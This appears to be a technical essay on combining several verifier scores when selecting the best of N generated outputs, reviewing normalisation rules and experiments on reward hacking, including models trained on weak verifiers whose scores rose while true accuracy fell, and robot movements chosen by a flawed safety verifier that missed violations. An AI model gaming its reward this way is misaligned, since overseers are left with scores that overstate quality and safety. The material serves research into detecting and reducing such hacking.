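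Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *SCORE* when selecting sound effects generated from text. One of their verifiers, CLAP, rates how well a sound matches its description from 0 to 1. The other, PQ, rates production quality from 0 to 10, but most of its scores fall between 5 and 7. Dividing PQ by ten gives both the same nominal range, but their distributions still differ widely in mean and variance, so the range of a scale is a poor guide to how far apart two candidates will score.

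### The rules on one set of candidates

The six clips below are fictitious. Their text scores span 4 points, ten times the 0.4 spanned by their synchronisation scores. The best possible average rank is 6.

| Clip | Text | Sync | Plain sum | Average rank | Min–max sum | z-score sum | Worse min–max score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 8.20 | 3.5 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
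| 2 | 7.6 | 0.34 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.38 | 6.18 | 3.5 | 0.90 | −0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 5.86 | 4.0 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 5.24 | 3.0 | 0.80 | −0.63 | 0.20 |

The plain sum picks clip 1, which has the best text score and the worst synchronisation. A weighted sum corrects this by multiplying the synchronisation score by a constant. Clip 2 wins when the constant is between about 2.9 and 10.5, clip 4 wins from there to about 32, and clip 5 wins above that. Someone has to choose the constant, and one that works well for these prompts and this model may not suit others.

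Jung and colleagues chose their weights by trial. With MMDisCo, another model that generates picture and sound together, they tried text weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, assigning the rest to synchronisation, and kept 0.2 because it produced the best overall result. The gain formula suggests that the two verifiers would have equal influence at a text weight of about 0.14, below the lowest value they tried. Selecting the best of ten by the text verifier alone raised its score by 0.664, and selecting by the synchronisation verifier alone raised that verifier's score by 0.108. Each gain is c_N times the standard deviation of the verifier's scores, so equal influence requires weights inversely proportional to the gains.

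Min–max normalisation sets the constant from the candidates' own scores. It subtracts each verifier's lowest score and divides by that verifier's range, so that every verifier's scores run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the same amount from all of a verifier's scores doesn't change the order of the clips, so here the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with a constant of 4/0.4 = 10, and clip 2 wins. Only the highest and lowest scores determine the constant, which makes the rule sensitive to outliers. If a badly broken seventh clip scores 0 for text and 0.20 for synchronisation, the range of the text scores doubles, the constant rises to 20, and the winner changes from clip 2 to clip 4, although neither clip has changed.

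z-score normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here too the subtraction makes no difference. The standard deviations of the two columns are 1.44 and 0.135, so the rule amounts to a constant of 10.7, which is just enough for clip 4 to beat clip 2. If the standard deviation comes from the candidates for one prompt, it is a rough estimate, typically wrong by about a third with five normally distributed candidates. *SCORE* takes the mean and standard deviation from a training set instead and adds a weight α between 0 and 1:

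reward = α · z_CLAP + (1 − α) · z_PQ

If there are five candidates and the two scores are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates, α = 0.5 gives a gain of 0.82 on each score. With α = 0.75, the gain is 1.10 on the first score and 0.37 on the second.

All of these rules are weighted sums, and none of them can choose clip 3. Clip 3 is 1.8 points behind clip 2 on text and only 0.04 ahead on synchronisation, so it beats clip 2 only if the synchronisation constant is above 45. It beats clip 4 only if the constant is below 2.8. Clip 3's scores fall between those of the other two clips, but on a graph of the two scores it lies below the straight line that joins them, so a weighted sum always gives at least one of them a higher total.

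Average rank replaces each score with its position in the set. It needs no common scale and an outlier can't distort it, but it treats a lead of 0.4 points the same as a lead of 1.8. *SCORE* objects to ranks for this reason, since the lost precision could have guided the search. With two verifiers, the rule picks the clip for which the number of clips it beats on both scores, minus the number that beat it on both, is largest. This is because winning on one score and losing on the other contributes the same amount to the sum of ranks however large the differences are. Clip 4 wins here solely because it beats clip 6 on both scores, and without clip 6 the remaining five clips would tie.

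Another approach is to put the scores on a common scale and keep the clip whose lowest score is highest. With min–max scores, this rule picks clip 3. It finds compromises that no weighted sum can, but it ignores every score except the lowest, so it would prefer a clip scoring 0.45 on both to one scoring 0.44 and 1.00. It also depends as much as any weighted sum on how the scores are scaled.

Minimum thresholds reject every clip that falls short on any verifier. With minimums of 5.5 for text and 0.35 for synchronisation, only clip 3 passes. Clip 2 misses the synchronisation minimum by 0.01 and is rejected despite being far ahead on text. Raising the text minimum to 6 would reject every clip. Small sets often have no clip that passes. If two uncorrelated verifiers each have their threshold at the median, a quarter of candidates pass both, and a set of five has no passing candidate 24% of the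 time. With four such verifiers, the figure is 72%. The rule also needs a way to choose when several clips pass, usually the best score on one verifier.

Breeders call selection by thresholds independent culling. Several studies that Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa review found that an index brought more improvement, at least under conditions such as normality. The index also did better than tandem selection, which improves one trait to a satisfactory level before moving on to the next. But the comparison gave the index an advantage, because it measured success by a weighted sum of the traits' genetic values. If a prompt asks for an owl's hoots, a silent clip may be worthless however good its picture. A threshold on the sound then expresses what the user wants better than any weight does, because the clip's merit isn't a sum of its separate qualities.

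A clip belongs to the Pareto set if no other clip scores at least as high on every verifier and higher on at least one. The set contains clips 1 to 5, and clip 6 is excluded because clip 4 beats it on both scores. The set can be found without scaling or weighting the scores. Apart from ties, every rule in this section picks a member of the set, so the rules differ only in which member they pick. Finding the set therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone must still choose a member by applying a further rule or looking at the clips. The set also tends to grow with each extra verifier. Among five candidates with independent scores, it has an average of 2.3 members with two verifiers, 3.3 with three and 4.1 with four.

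### Adaptive Reward Weighting

Jung and colleagues object that the usual rules are static, either because someone fixes the weights in advance or because the normalisation depends on statistics that may not suit new prompts. Their alternative, Adaptive Reward Weighting, learns a scale σ_k for each verifier k while the system is in use, and combines the scores as

R = Σ_k w_k · r_k / (σ_k + ε)

where r_k is the verifier's raw score, w_k is an optional preference weight and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For best-of-N it works as follows:

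1. Generate the candidates, score each with every verifier, and add the raw scores to a history for that verifier. The history accumulates scores from earlier prompts as well.
2. Compute the variance of each history, Var(r_k).
3. Write the scale as σ_k² = exp(s_k), which keeps it positive, and adjust every s_k by 50 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, to reduce the loss below.
4. Compute R for each candidate with the new scales and return the candidate with the highest R.

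The printed loss is

L = Σ_k ( ½ · exp(−s_k) · Var(r_k) + ½ · |s_k| )

and Jung and colleagues adapted it from a method for balancing several tasks in training. Its first term pushes the scale up when a verifier's scores vary widely, which reduces that verifier's influence, and the second term stops the scale from growing without limit.

Evolutionary search needs an extra step because the scales change between rounds, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. After each round, the program updates the scales from the whole history and then recomputes R for every candidate it has generated for the current prompt. Otherwise, an early clip could survive as an elite only because the first scales happened to favour it.

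The loss is simple enough to minimise by hand. Write V for the variance and drop the index. For s above zero, |s| = s, and the derivative is

dL/ds = ½ · (1 − V · e^(−s))

which is zero when e^s = V. That solution lies above zero only if V exceeds 1. For s below zero, |s| = −s, and the derivative is −½ · (1 + V · e^(−s)), which is always negative, so the loss keeps falling until s reaches zero. The minimum is therefore at

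σ² = e^s = max(1, V)

A verifier whose variance is below 1 gets a scale of 1, so its scores go into the sum unchanged. If every verifier has a variance below 1, the method as printed is the same as the plain sum it was meant to improve on.

Without the absolute value, the second term is ½s. The derivative is then ½ · (1 − V · e^(−s)) everywhere, and the minimum is at σ² = V for any variance, which is the z-score scale. The loss is then, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance e^s. The minimum is finite, so the absolute value isn't needed to keep s from diverging.

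The published scores indicate which version produced the results. With JavisDiT and five candidates, selecting by one verifier alone raised the text score by 0.438 and the synchronisation score by 0.063. Dividing these gains by 1.163, the expected maximum of five standard normal draws, gives typical standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.054 among the candidates for one prompt. If both scales were 1, the text verifier would have seven times the influence, and two uncorrelated scores would keep 99% and 14% of their separate gains. Under Adaptive Reward Weighting, the text and synchronisation scores kept 71% and 78%, close to the 71% each expected under equal influence.

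The experiments probably used ½s, or something equivalent, and the bars are probably a slip in the paper. The printed loss could give the two scores equal influence if the text scores varied much more between prompts than within them, since the history mixes prompts, but the variation needed is implausibly large. The synchronisation scores average around 0.2 and can hardly have a variance above 1, so their scale would be 1. Equal influence would then require a text scale of about 7, and hence a variance near 50. Text scores that average −0.48 and differ by a few tenths within a prompt are very unlikely to vary that much.

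If so, the optimisation is a roundabout way to compute a standard deviation. Jung and colleagues report that three different optimisers reach nearly the same scales within 50 to 100 steps, as expected when the answer has a closed form. Until the scales settle, the method can lag behind the direct calculation. At the learning rate used here, 0.05, Adam moves s by roughly 0.05 per step at most, or about 2.5 in 50 steps, so a scale that started at 1 could fall only to about 0.29 on the first prompt. Once the scales settle, Adaptive Reward Weighting and equally weighted z-scores choose the same clip if both estimate the spread from the same data. The practical novelty of Adaptive Reward Weighting is that it estimates the spread from a running history and so needs no training set.

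Pooling scores across prompts has a drawback, which *SCORE*'s training-set statistics share. Selection compares candidates for one prompt, but the pooled standard deviation also reflects differences between prompts. Suppose text scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a prompt, and the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 because some prompts are much harder than others. The pooled standard deviation is √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12. Suppose synchronisation scores have standard deviations of 0.1 within prompts and 0.05 between them, which gives a pooled value of 0.112. After division by the pooled values, the candidates for one prompt have a spread of 0.45 in text and 0.89 in synchronisation. With five candidates, text gains 0.52 and synchronisation 1.04, although both histories now have a variance of 1. A running history also makes the winner for one prompt depend on which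 prompts came before it. Averaging the variances within prompts would avoid the first problem.

### What equal variance leaves out

Scaling removes differences that come only from the units of measurement, but it does not account for how much users care about each quality. A change of one standard deviation in picture quality may be barely visible, while a change of one standard deviation in synchronisation may separate a convincing clip from an absurd one. Scaling counts the two changes equally. Preference weights such as w_k can express the difference in importance, but they have to be set separately.

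Variance also doesn't show how reliable a verifier is. Suppose one of two standardised scores comes from a perfect verifier and the other from a random number generator. Both have a variance of 1, so they get equal weight. The quality that the perfect verifier measures then rises by 0.82 instead of 1.16, a 29% loss that brings the user no other benefit. Any rule based only on the spread of the scores would treat the random numbers as an objective.

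Less extreme cases call for the true share h² from the Gaussian model of verifier error, the fraction of a score's variance that reflects real quality. Suppose two verifiers measure unrelated qualities and have unrelated errors, with h² = 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Selection among five candidates on their weighted standardised scores gives the following gains, each in standard deviations of the true quality:

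| Aim of the weights | Ratio of weights | First quality | Second quality | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gains in the scores | 1 : 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Highest total of true gains | 2.1 : 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Equal true gains | 1 : 2.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Equal weights raise both scores by 0.82, but the first quality improves twice as much as the second, so equal gains in score are weak evidence of equal gains in quality. A developer who wants the largest total improvement in quality should give more weight to the reliable verifier. One who wants both qualities to improve equally should give more weight to the other verifier and accept a smaller total.

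*The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) lists the constants breeders need to choose good weights: each trait's relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability (h²), and the observed and genetic correlations between each pair of traits. Adaptive Reward Weighting and z-scores supply the standard deviations. Neither method uses the correlations among the scores, which are available from the same data and would reveal redundant verifiers. Heritability and the genetic correlations correspond to facts about true quality, so estimating them requires a held-out measure.

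Even breeders often resort to weighting traits by their spread. *Strategies for implementing genomic selection in a public soybean breeding program* sets the weights for yield, oil and protein from each trait's genetic standard deviation, as a practical way to balance different scales, and notes that economic values could have been used instead. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa report that no general method exists for assigning economic weights, which can change with time and place. They helped develop an index that instead derives its weights from a matrix of the traits' heritabilities. This index still needs estimates of how the measurements relate to the genetic values, which rescaling cannot supply.

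## Controlled experiments in which true quality can be measured

Experimenters can measure how much of a gain in score is real when they have a better judge of quality than the verifier, such as an answer key, an accurate simulator or a much stronger model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised outputs against smaller reward models, both by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

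Afrin and Shihab review two early tests of whether ensembles of reward models reduce hacking. Coste and colleagues compared averaging the ensemble's scores with more cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score. The cautious rules could greatly reduce hacking, particularly when the reward models were trained on partly wrong labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that perform alike on their training data can disagree sharply about the outputs that optimisation produces. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate hacking, because all their members rewarded some of the same faults.

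Later training experiments confirmed this limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models, including the one being trained, judged each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the verdict "Yes". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the quality of a single verifier instead, using the majority vote of a panel of judges as the reference. The weaker verifier agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. Training on the weaker verifier sharply raised the scores it gave, but the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. Training on the stronger verifier reduced the gap, though the panel still rejected a fair number of the criteria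 that this verifier newly marked as met.

Selecting among a fixed model's outputs puts less pressure on a verifier than training does. In the 2026 selection experiments, extra candidates usually helped or did little harm, but in a few cases they did a lot of harm.

### Panels of judges

Afrin and Shihab first tested their formulas on simulated data. They drew qualities and errors from normal distributions for 50,000 prompts in each of 120 settings, with one to eight judges, two to 32 candidates and error correlations from 0 to 0.9. No average exceeded its theoretical bound, and lost quality was never more than 12% of its bound. A noisy reference inflated the panel's apparent error by about the predicted amount, and combining two independent references removed the inflation. Because the data were generated to meet the theorems' assumptions, the test checks the algebra and the code but gives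 no evidence about how real judges err.

Their first audit of real reward models drew panels from five models in three families and used a sixth, from the Llama family, as the reference. Two small language models each wrote 32 candidates per prompt. On 200 test prompts, the results for one judge and for four were as follows:

| Generator | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Winner's overstatement | Lost quality |
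| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Going from one judge to four cut the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but cut lost quality by only 10% and 16%. In the Gaussian example, too, averaging removed more false gain than it added true gain. The comparison of one judge with four includes only one panel of each size, so the improvement may come from which judges joined rather than how many there were.

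A second audit avoided this by testing all 31 possible panels of one to five judges. It also replaced the model-based reference with the exact answers to GSM8K problems. The generator, a version of SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, solved only 3% of the problems. With 32 candidates for each of 120 test problems, the average single judge picked a correct answer about 7% of the time, and the mean score of all five judges picked one 10% of the time. A perfect verifier would have picked one 37% of the time.

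Afrin and Shihab also compared the mean with four other ways of combining the five judges, including the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement. Each of these solved one problem more or one fewer than the mean, so the test couldn't show whether any was better. Coste and colleagues' finding in favour of cautious rules may still hold under stronger optimisation, but with 32 candidates and so few correct answers, this test showed no sign of it. However, the best single judge, chosen on separate data, overstated the quality of the answers it selected by clearly more than the mean did.

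### How often extra candidates do harm

Gui and colleagues looked for cases in which quality falls as N grows. They first tested artificial verifiers that had errors from known distributions and selected from up to 512 candidates. Quality kept rising with Gaussian errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. It declined in every setting with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theorem implies an eventual decline. Verifiers with Gaussian errors that were largest on bad outputs could reduce quality below that of naive sampling. Quality declined with one of these verifiers even though its rank accuracy was 0.83, meaning it ordered roughly 83% of pairs correctly.

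In a test with real reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

The clear failure came when a reward model called Tulu scored answers to MATH-500 without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. Removing the questions also changed the usual chat format, which may have caused much of the drop. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept that format, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error.

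Their widest test covered 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 responses per prompt and verifiable outcomes. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average response. The other six all involved MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy as soon as there was any selection. The losses were 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, despite its 340 billion parameters.

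These results narrow the lesson of 2023. True quality can rise and then fall as N grows, but this was far from universal at the budgets tested. Whether it happens depends on the combination of task and reward model. The shape of the score distribution was little help in predicting it. Kwa and colleagues had found that the scores of a Starling model were close to normally distributed. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict where limiting N would help, but their predictions were worse than chance.

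### Robot movements chosen for progress and safety

The controlled experiment most similar to choosing a clip by two scores comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected a robot arm's movements by task progress and safety. The model π0.5 generated these movements as short sequences of actions, based on camera images and a written instruction.

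At each decision the model proposed N sequences, with N between 1 and 75. A physics simulator predicted the first five control steps of each, and the program executed the one with the highest

R = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · T

The safety score S is 0 if the simulator predicts no violations and falls towards −1 as predicted violations accumulate. Violations include touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The task score T runs from −1 to 1 and rewards approaching the object, grasping it and moving it to its goal. An episode has at most 200 control steps, so the program makes up to 40 choices, and a bad choice can spoil later ones.

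The robot was simulated, so the verifier could use either an exact copy of its world or a copy with one of three deliberate errors. One error added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two made the verifier's arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Khattar and colleagues also scored each chosen movement in the exact copy, which gave its "clean" reward. They ran 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark ten times each. An episode counted as a safe completion only if the robot finished the task without a violation.

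| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, none of the errors made selection worse than naive sampling, but position noise removed nearly all of the benefit. With the arm too strong, selection kept two thirds of the exact verifier's gain in safe completion but only 14% of its reduction in violations. With the arm too weak, it kept 82% and 43%. Each violation rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so these shares are rough, but both errors in the arm seem to have weakened the reduction in violations more than the gain in safe completion.

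This loss was hard to see in the average reward. With either error in the arm, the predicted reward of the chosen movements was only about a fifth higher than their clean reward. Violations are rare, so a verifier can be nearly right on average and still miss many of them. The gap was far larger under position noise, where the predicted reward was 0.190 and the clean reward was 0.020.

Some tasks and groups of tasks did much worse as N grew:

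| Task or group | Verifier error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Working near people, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

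In the soda task, the success rate fell but the robot's behavior stayed safe. Safety fell in the banana task even though the robot placed the banana in every episode, so a developer who recorded only task completion would have missed the problem.

Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and each single-task figure is based on ten episodes. With 18 repetitions per case, the decline near people remained, but the decline around obstacles was weaker. In both groups the predicted reward also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so neither clearly shows a score rising while quality falls. The task of placing a frying pan, tested with position noise, comes closer. Between N = 5 and N = 75, its predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while its clean reward slipped from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task under this noise, but its success rate reached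 100% with the exact verifier.

The experiment also separates trade-offs from verifier errors. In a trade-off, the verifier predicts a violation but the task score outweighs it. This depends on the weights and can happen even with an exact verifier. Verifier hacking is when a violation occurs that the verifier did not predict. In 400 episodes on the two easier levels, raising N from 5 to 75 increased these missed violations from 17 to 50 with the arm too weak and from 16 to 42 with the arm too strong.

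For position noise, Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions under a rule that discards every movement with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining movement with the best task score. Missed violations rose from 95 to 161. Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions that they left out at N = 5 because no movement looked safe. By N = 50, all 268 had a candidate that looked safe.

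Such a rule sets a minimum threshold on safety. Replacing the weighted sum with this rule helps with violations that the verifier detects, but it can't prevent those the verifier misses. If the weighted sum picks a movement that looks safe to the verifier, that movement already has the highest task score among those that look safe, so the threshold rule picks it too.

### Taking fewer candidates

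The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates (a smaller N). With a good verifier, the resulting loss in quality depends on how much better the best of many candidates is than the best of a few. In the robot study the loss would have been slight, because the exact verifier already raised the safe completion rate to about 50% with five candidates. In the Gaussian example with a perfect verifier, cutting the pool from 100 candidates to ten lowers the gain in quality from 2.51 to 1.54.

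Gui and colleagues rate a sample of outputs and limit N only if the highest-scoring ones are worse than average. They then check the limit on other prompts. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over best-of-32. Nearly all of that gain came from the six combinations where the highest-scoring outputs were worse than average. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points in those six and barely changed on average in the rest. Ordinary rank accuracy identified the cases that needed a limit about as well as their tail measure did, but it does not indicate which N to use.

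### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always takes the top score, however small its lead. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities

p_i = exp(λ · r_i) / Σ_j exp(λ · r_j)

where r_i is candidate i's score. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. Suppose three clips score 2, 1 and 0. With λ = 1 their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 3 they are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. If the top score is a mistake, the first setting avoids it a third of the time. If all the scores are right, the same setting lowers average quality from 2 to 1.58, and λ = 3 lowers it to 1.95.

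Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, with one setting instead of two. It selects the highest-scoring candidate, but the number of candidates is 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the outputs follow the exponential target distribution almost exactly, and more closely than best-of-N outputs do. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score.

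Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of soft selection with 75 candidates. They first divided the scores by their typical spread within a decision, and they call the resulting strength β. The table gives the most successful setting for each error:

| Verifier error | β | Safe completion, ordinary → soft | Violations, ordinary → soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
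| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

Two of the soft settings did better on safe completion than ordinary selection with the exact verifier, which reached 49.8%. These gains call for some caution, because a faulty verifier can hardly contain more information than an exact one. One possible reason for them is chance. The difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the episodes are treated as independent, and picking the best of four settings from the same runs tends to select one that was lucky. Another possible reason is that the exact verifier looks only five steps ahead. The movement it scores highest need not lead to the best episode, so some hedging may help even when the scores have no errors.

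Very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the benefit. The best setting also depended on the type of error the verifier made, which developers seldom know in advance.

The public collection of responses gives an estimate of how many points soft selection loses when the verifier works. Soft selection gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, the same as the limit on N, but only 0.68 points over all 65, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The loss is small, but a developer who uses soft selection on every task accepts it even where nothing was wrong.

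### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

A reward model is least trustworthy on outputs unlike any it has seen. Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of such outputs before choosing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, rank candidates by

r(x,y) − λ · α(x,y)

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and α measures unfamiliarity. To obtain α, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its errors are small on responses like those in its training data and larger on others, so the squared error serves as α. A network that copies too well is less useful, because it also succeeds on unfamiliar responses. In their tests the larger networks reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse choices.

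A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and exact answers decided which were correct. The penalty network had seen only GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
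| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline in all three sets. Used alone, it also beat the reward model alone in every set, although it does not assess whether an answer is correct. On the two harder sets, combining it with the reward model gave worse results than using the penalty alone. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring the expected format, which would help less where good outputs vary widely in form.

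Accuracy rose and then fell with every reward model in the GSM8K comparison, so the comparison does not show how much gain the penalty would sacrifice with a good one. The gain formula for combined scores allows a rough estimate. In the test of penalty strength, where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 the penalty alone, 0.8 worked best on GSM8K. If the reward model were perfect, unfamiliarity were unrelated to quality, and both scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a strength of 0.8 would keep only 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 24% of the possible gain, while a strength of 0.4 would keep 83%. A penalty strong enough to correct for a bad verifier can therefore lose most of the gain from a good one. It also lowers the scores of outputs that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

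Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method by Huang, Block and others, which limits how far the selected outputs as a whole may depart from the model's usual ones. The method keeps accuracy from falling as N grows, but they say it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Refitting the weights between scores

A developer can weight scores according to their reliability. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit the weights to a small sample of candidates with true ratings. The procedure starts with every weight at 1, computes the average true rating of the candidates that soft selection would pick, and adjusts the weights step by step to raise that average. A weight can become negative, so even a verifier that is wrong more often than right can be useful.

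For questions with two possible answers and normally distributed evidence, they derive how accurate the combined choice can be. If m equally good scorers have errors with correlation η and standard deviation σ, and each scorer's average evidence for the right answer is 1, the accuracy is

Φ(√(m / (σ² · (1 + (m−1)η))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity m/(1 + (m−1)η) is the effective number of verifiers again. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time, four with independent errors 98%, and four with η = 0.5 only 90%. Refitting the weights can't recover the difference, because these scorers are interchangeable and equal weights are already optimal. Wang and colleagues report that fitted weights made selection more robust without lowering performance. One of their tests used an artificial verifier that rewarded wrong answers at a set rate.

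Khattar and colleagues applied the method to the robot's two scores. For the group of tasks near people, with the arm too strong and N = 75, fitted weights brought safe completion to 43 of 50 episodes, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across all the evaluation cases, the result was mixed:

| Verifier error | Fitted weights, safety : task | Safe completion, original → fitted | Violations, original → fitted |
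| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position noise | 0 : 8.4 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 6.8 : 5.4 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 5.8 : 12.1 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Under position noise, the procedure set the safety score's weight to zero. This is a sensible way to maximise a total when one score has become unreliable, but it leaves safety unchecked. Violations rose slightly, though the rise is within sampling error. A developer who cares about safety should improve the safety verifier before accepting a weight of zero.

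The comparison also can't separate two effects of the fitted weights, which change both how sharply the program selects and how it balances the scores. When the arm was too weak, a given difference in safety counted about a third as much as before, and a given difference in task progress about a quarter as much. The worse results may come from softer selection, a poor balance, or fitting on only three cases that represented the rest badly.

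Refitting the weights cannot help when the verifier is exact, because the original equal weights already match the definition of the clean reward and a fit to a small sample can only move them away from it. The ratings also take a lot of computation. For each error in the arm, the final fit used 90 decisions with 75 candidates each, which required replaying 6,750 movements in the exact simulator.

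### Measured quality and human judgement

All these references replace human judgement with something easier to compute. When the reference is another model, it may share the verifier's faults and so miss some of the hacking. Its scores may also reflect different preferences, so a fall in them need not mean that people would like the output less. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as references. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, which had no correct answer, the two models' rankings tended to conflict, and the estimated loss of quality depended on which model was used as the reference.

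Exact answers avoid this problem because they measure only part of a solution's quality. A correct final number does not show that the explanation is clear or that the earlier steps are sound. People also rarely disagree on tasks that can be checked exactly, so these tasks are poor models of tasks where quality is a matter of taste.

Simulated errors are also limited because the experimenter chooses them. Random position noise and a mis-set arm are plausible faults in a physics simulator, but a learned verifier of pictures or sound may fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate. The robot study also gave its objectives fixed, equal weights. A simulator can accurately count completed tasks and collisions, but the people who will work beside the robot should decide how many completed tasks are worth one collision.

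## Benchmark studies of images, audio and silent video

Images and sounds have no single correct answer to check against, so researchers use a verifier to select outputs and other models to rate them. Those models may share the verifier's errors or score different qualities, so these studies can show which scores selection raises and by how much, but not how much true quality changed.

### What the verifiers measure

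Most of the image studies use the same three verifiers. CLIPScore measures semantic alignment. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs to give matching pairs similar directions. Ma and colleagues compute the score as

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos θ, 0)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A typical score of 0.71 corresponds to a cosine of 0.28.

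The aesthetic predictor rates an image's looks from 0 to 10 without using the prompt. Its score is a weighted sum of the entries in CLIP's image vector, with weights fitted to human ratings, and it tends to favour stylised pictures. CLIPScore uses the same image vector, so neither verifier can detect a detail that CLIP's image network misses.

ImageReward predicts which images people would prefer. Its training data include human ratings and rankings of how well images match the prompt, how good they look and how harmless they are, so it overlaps with both of the others.

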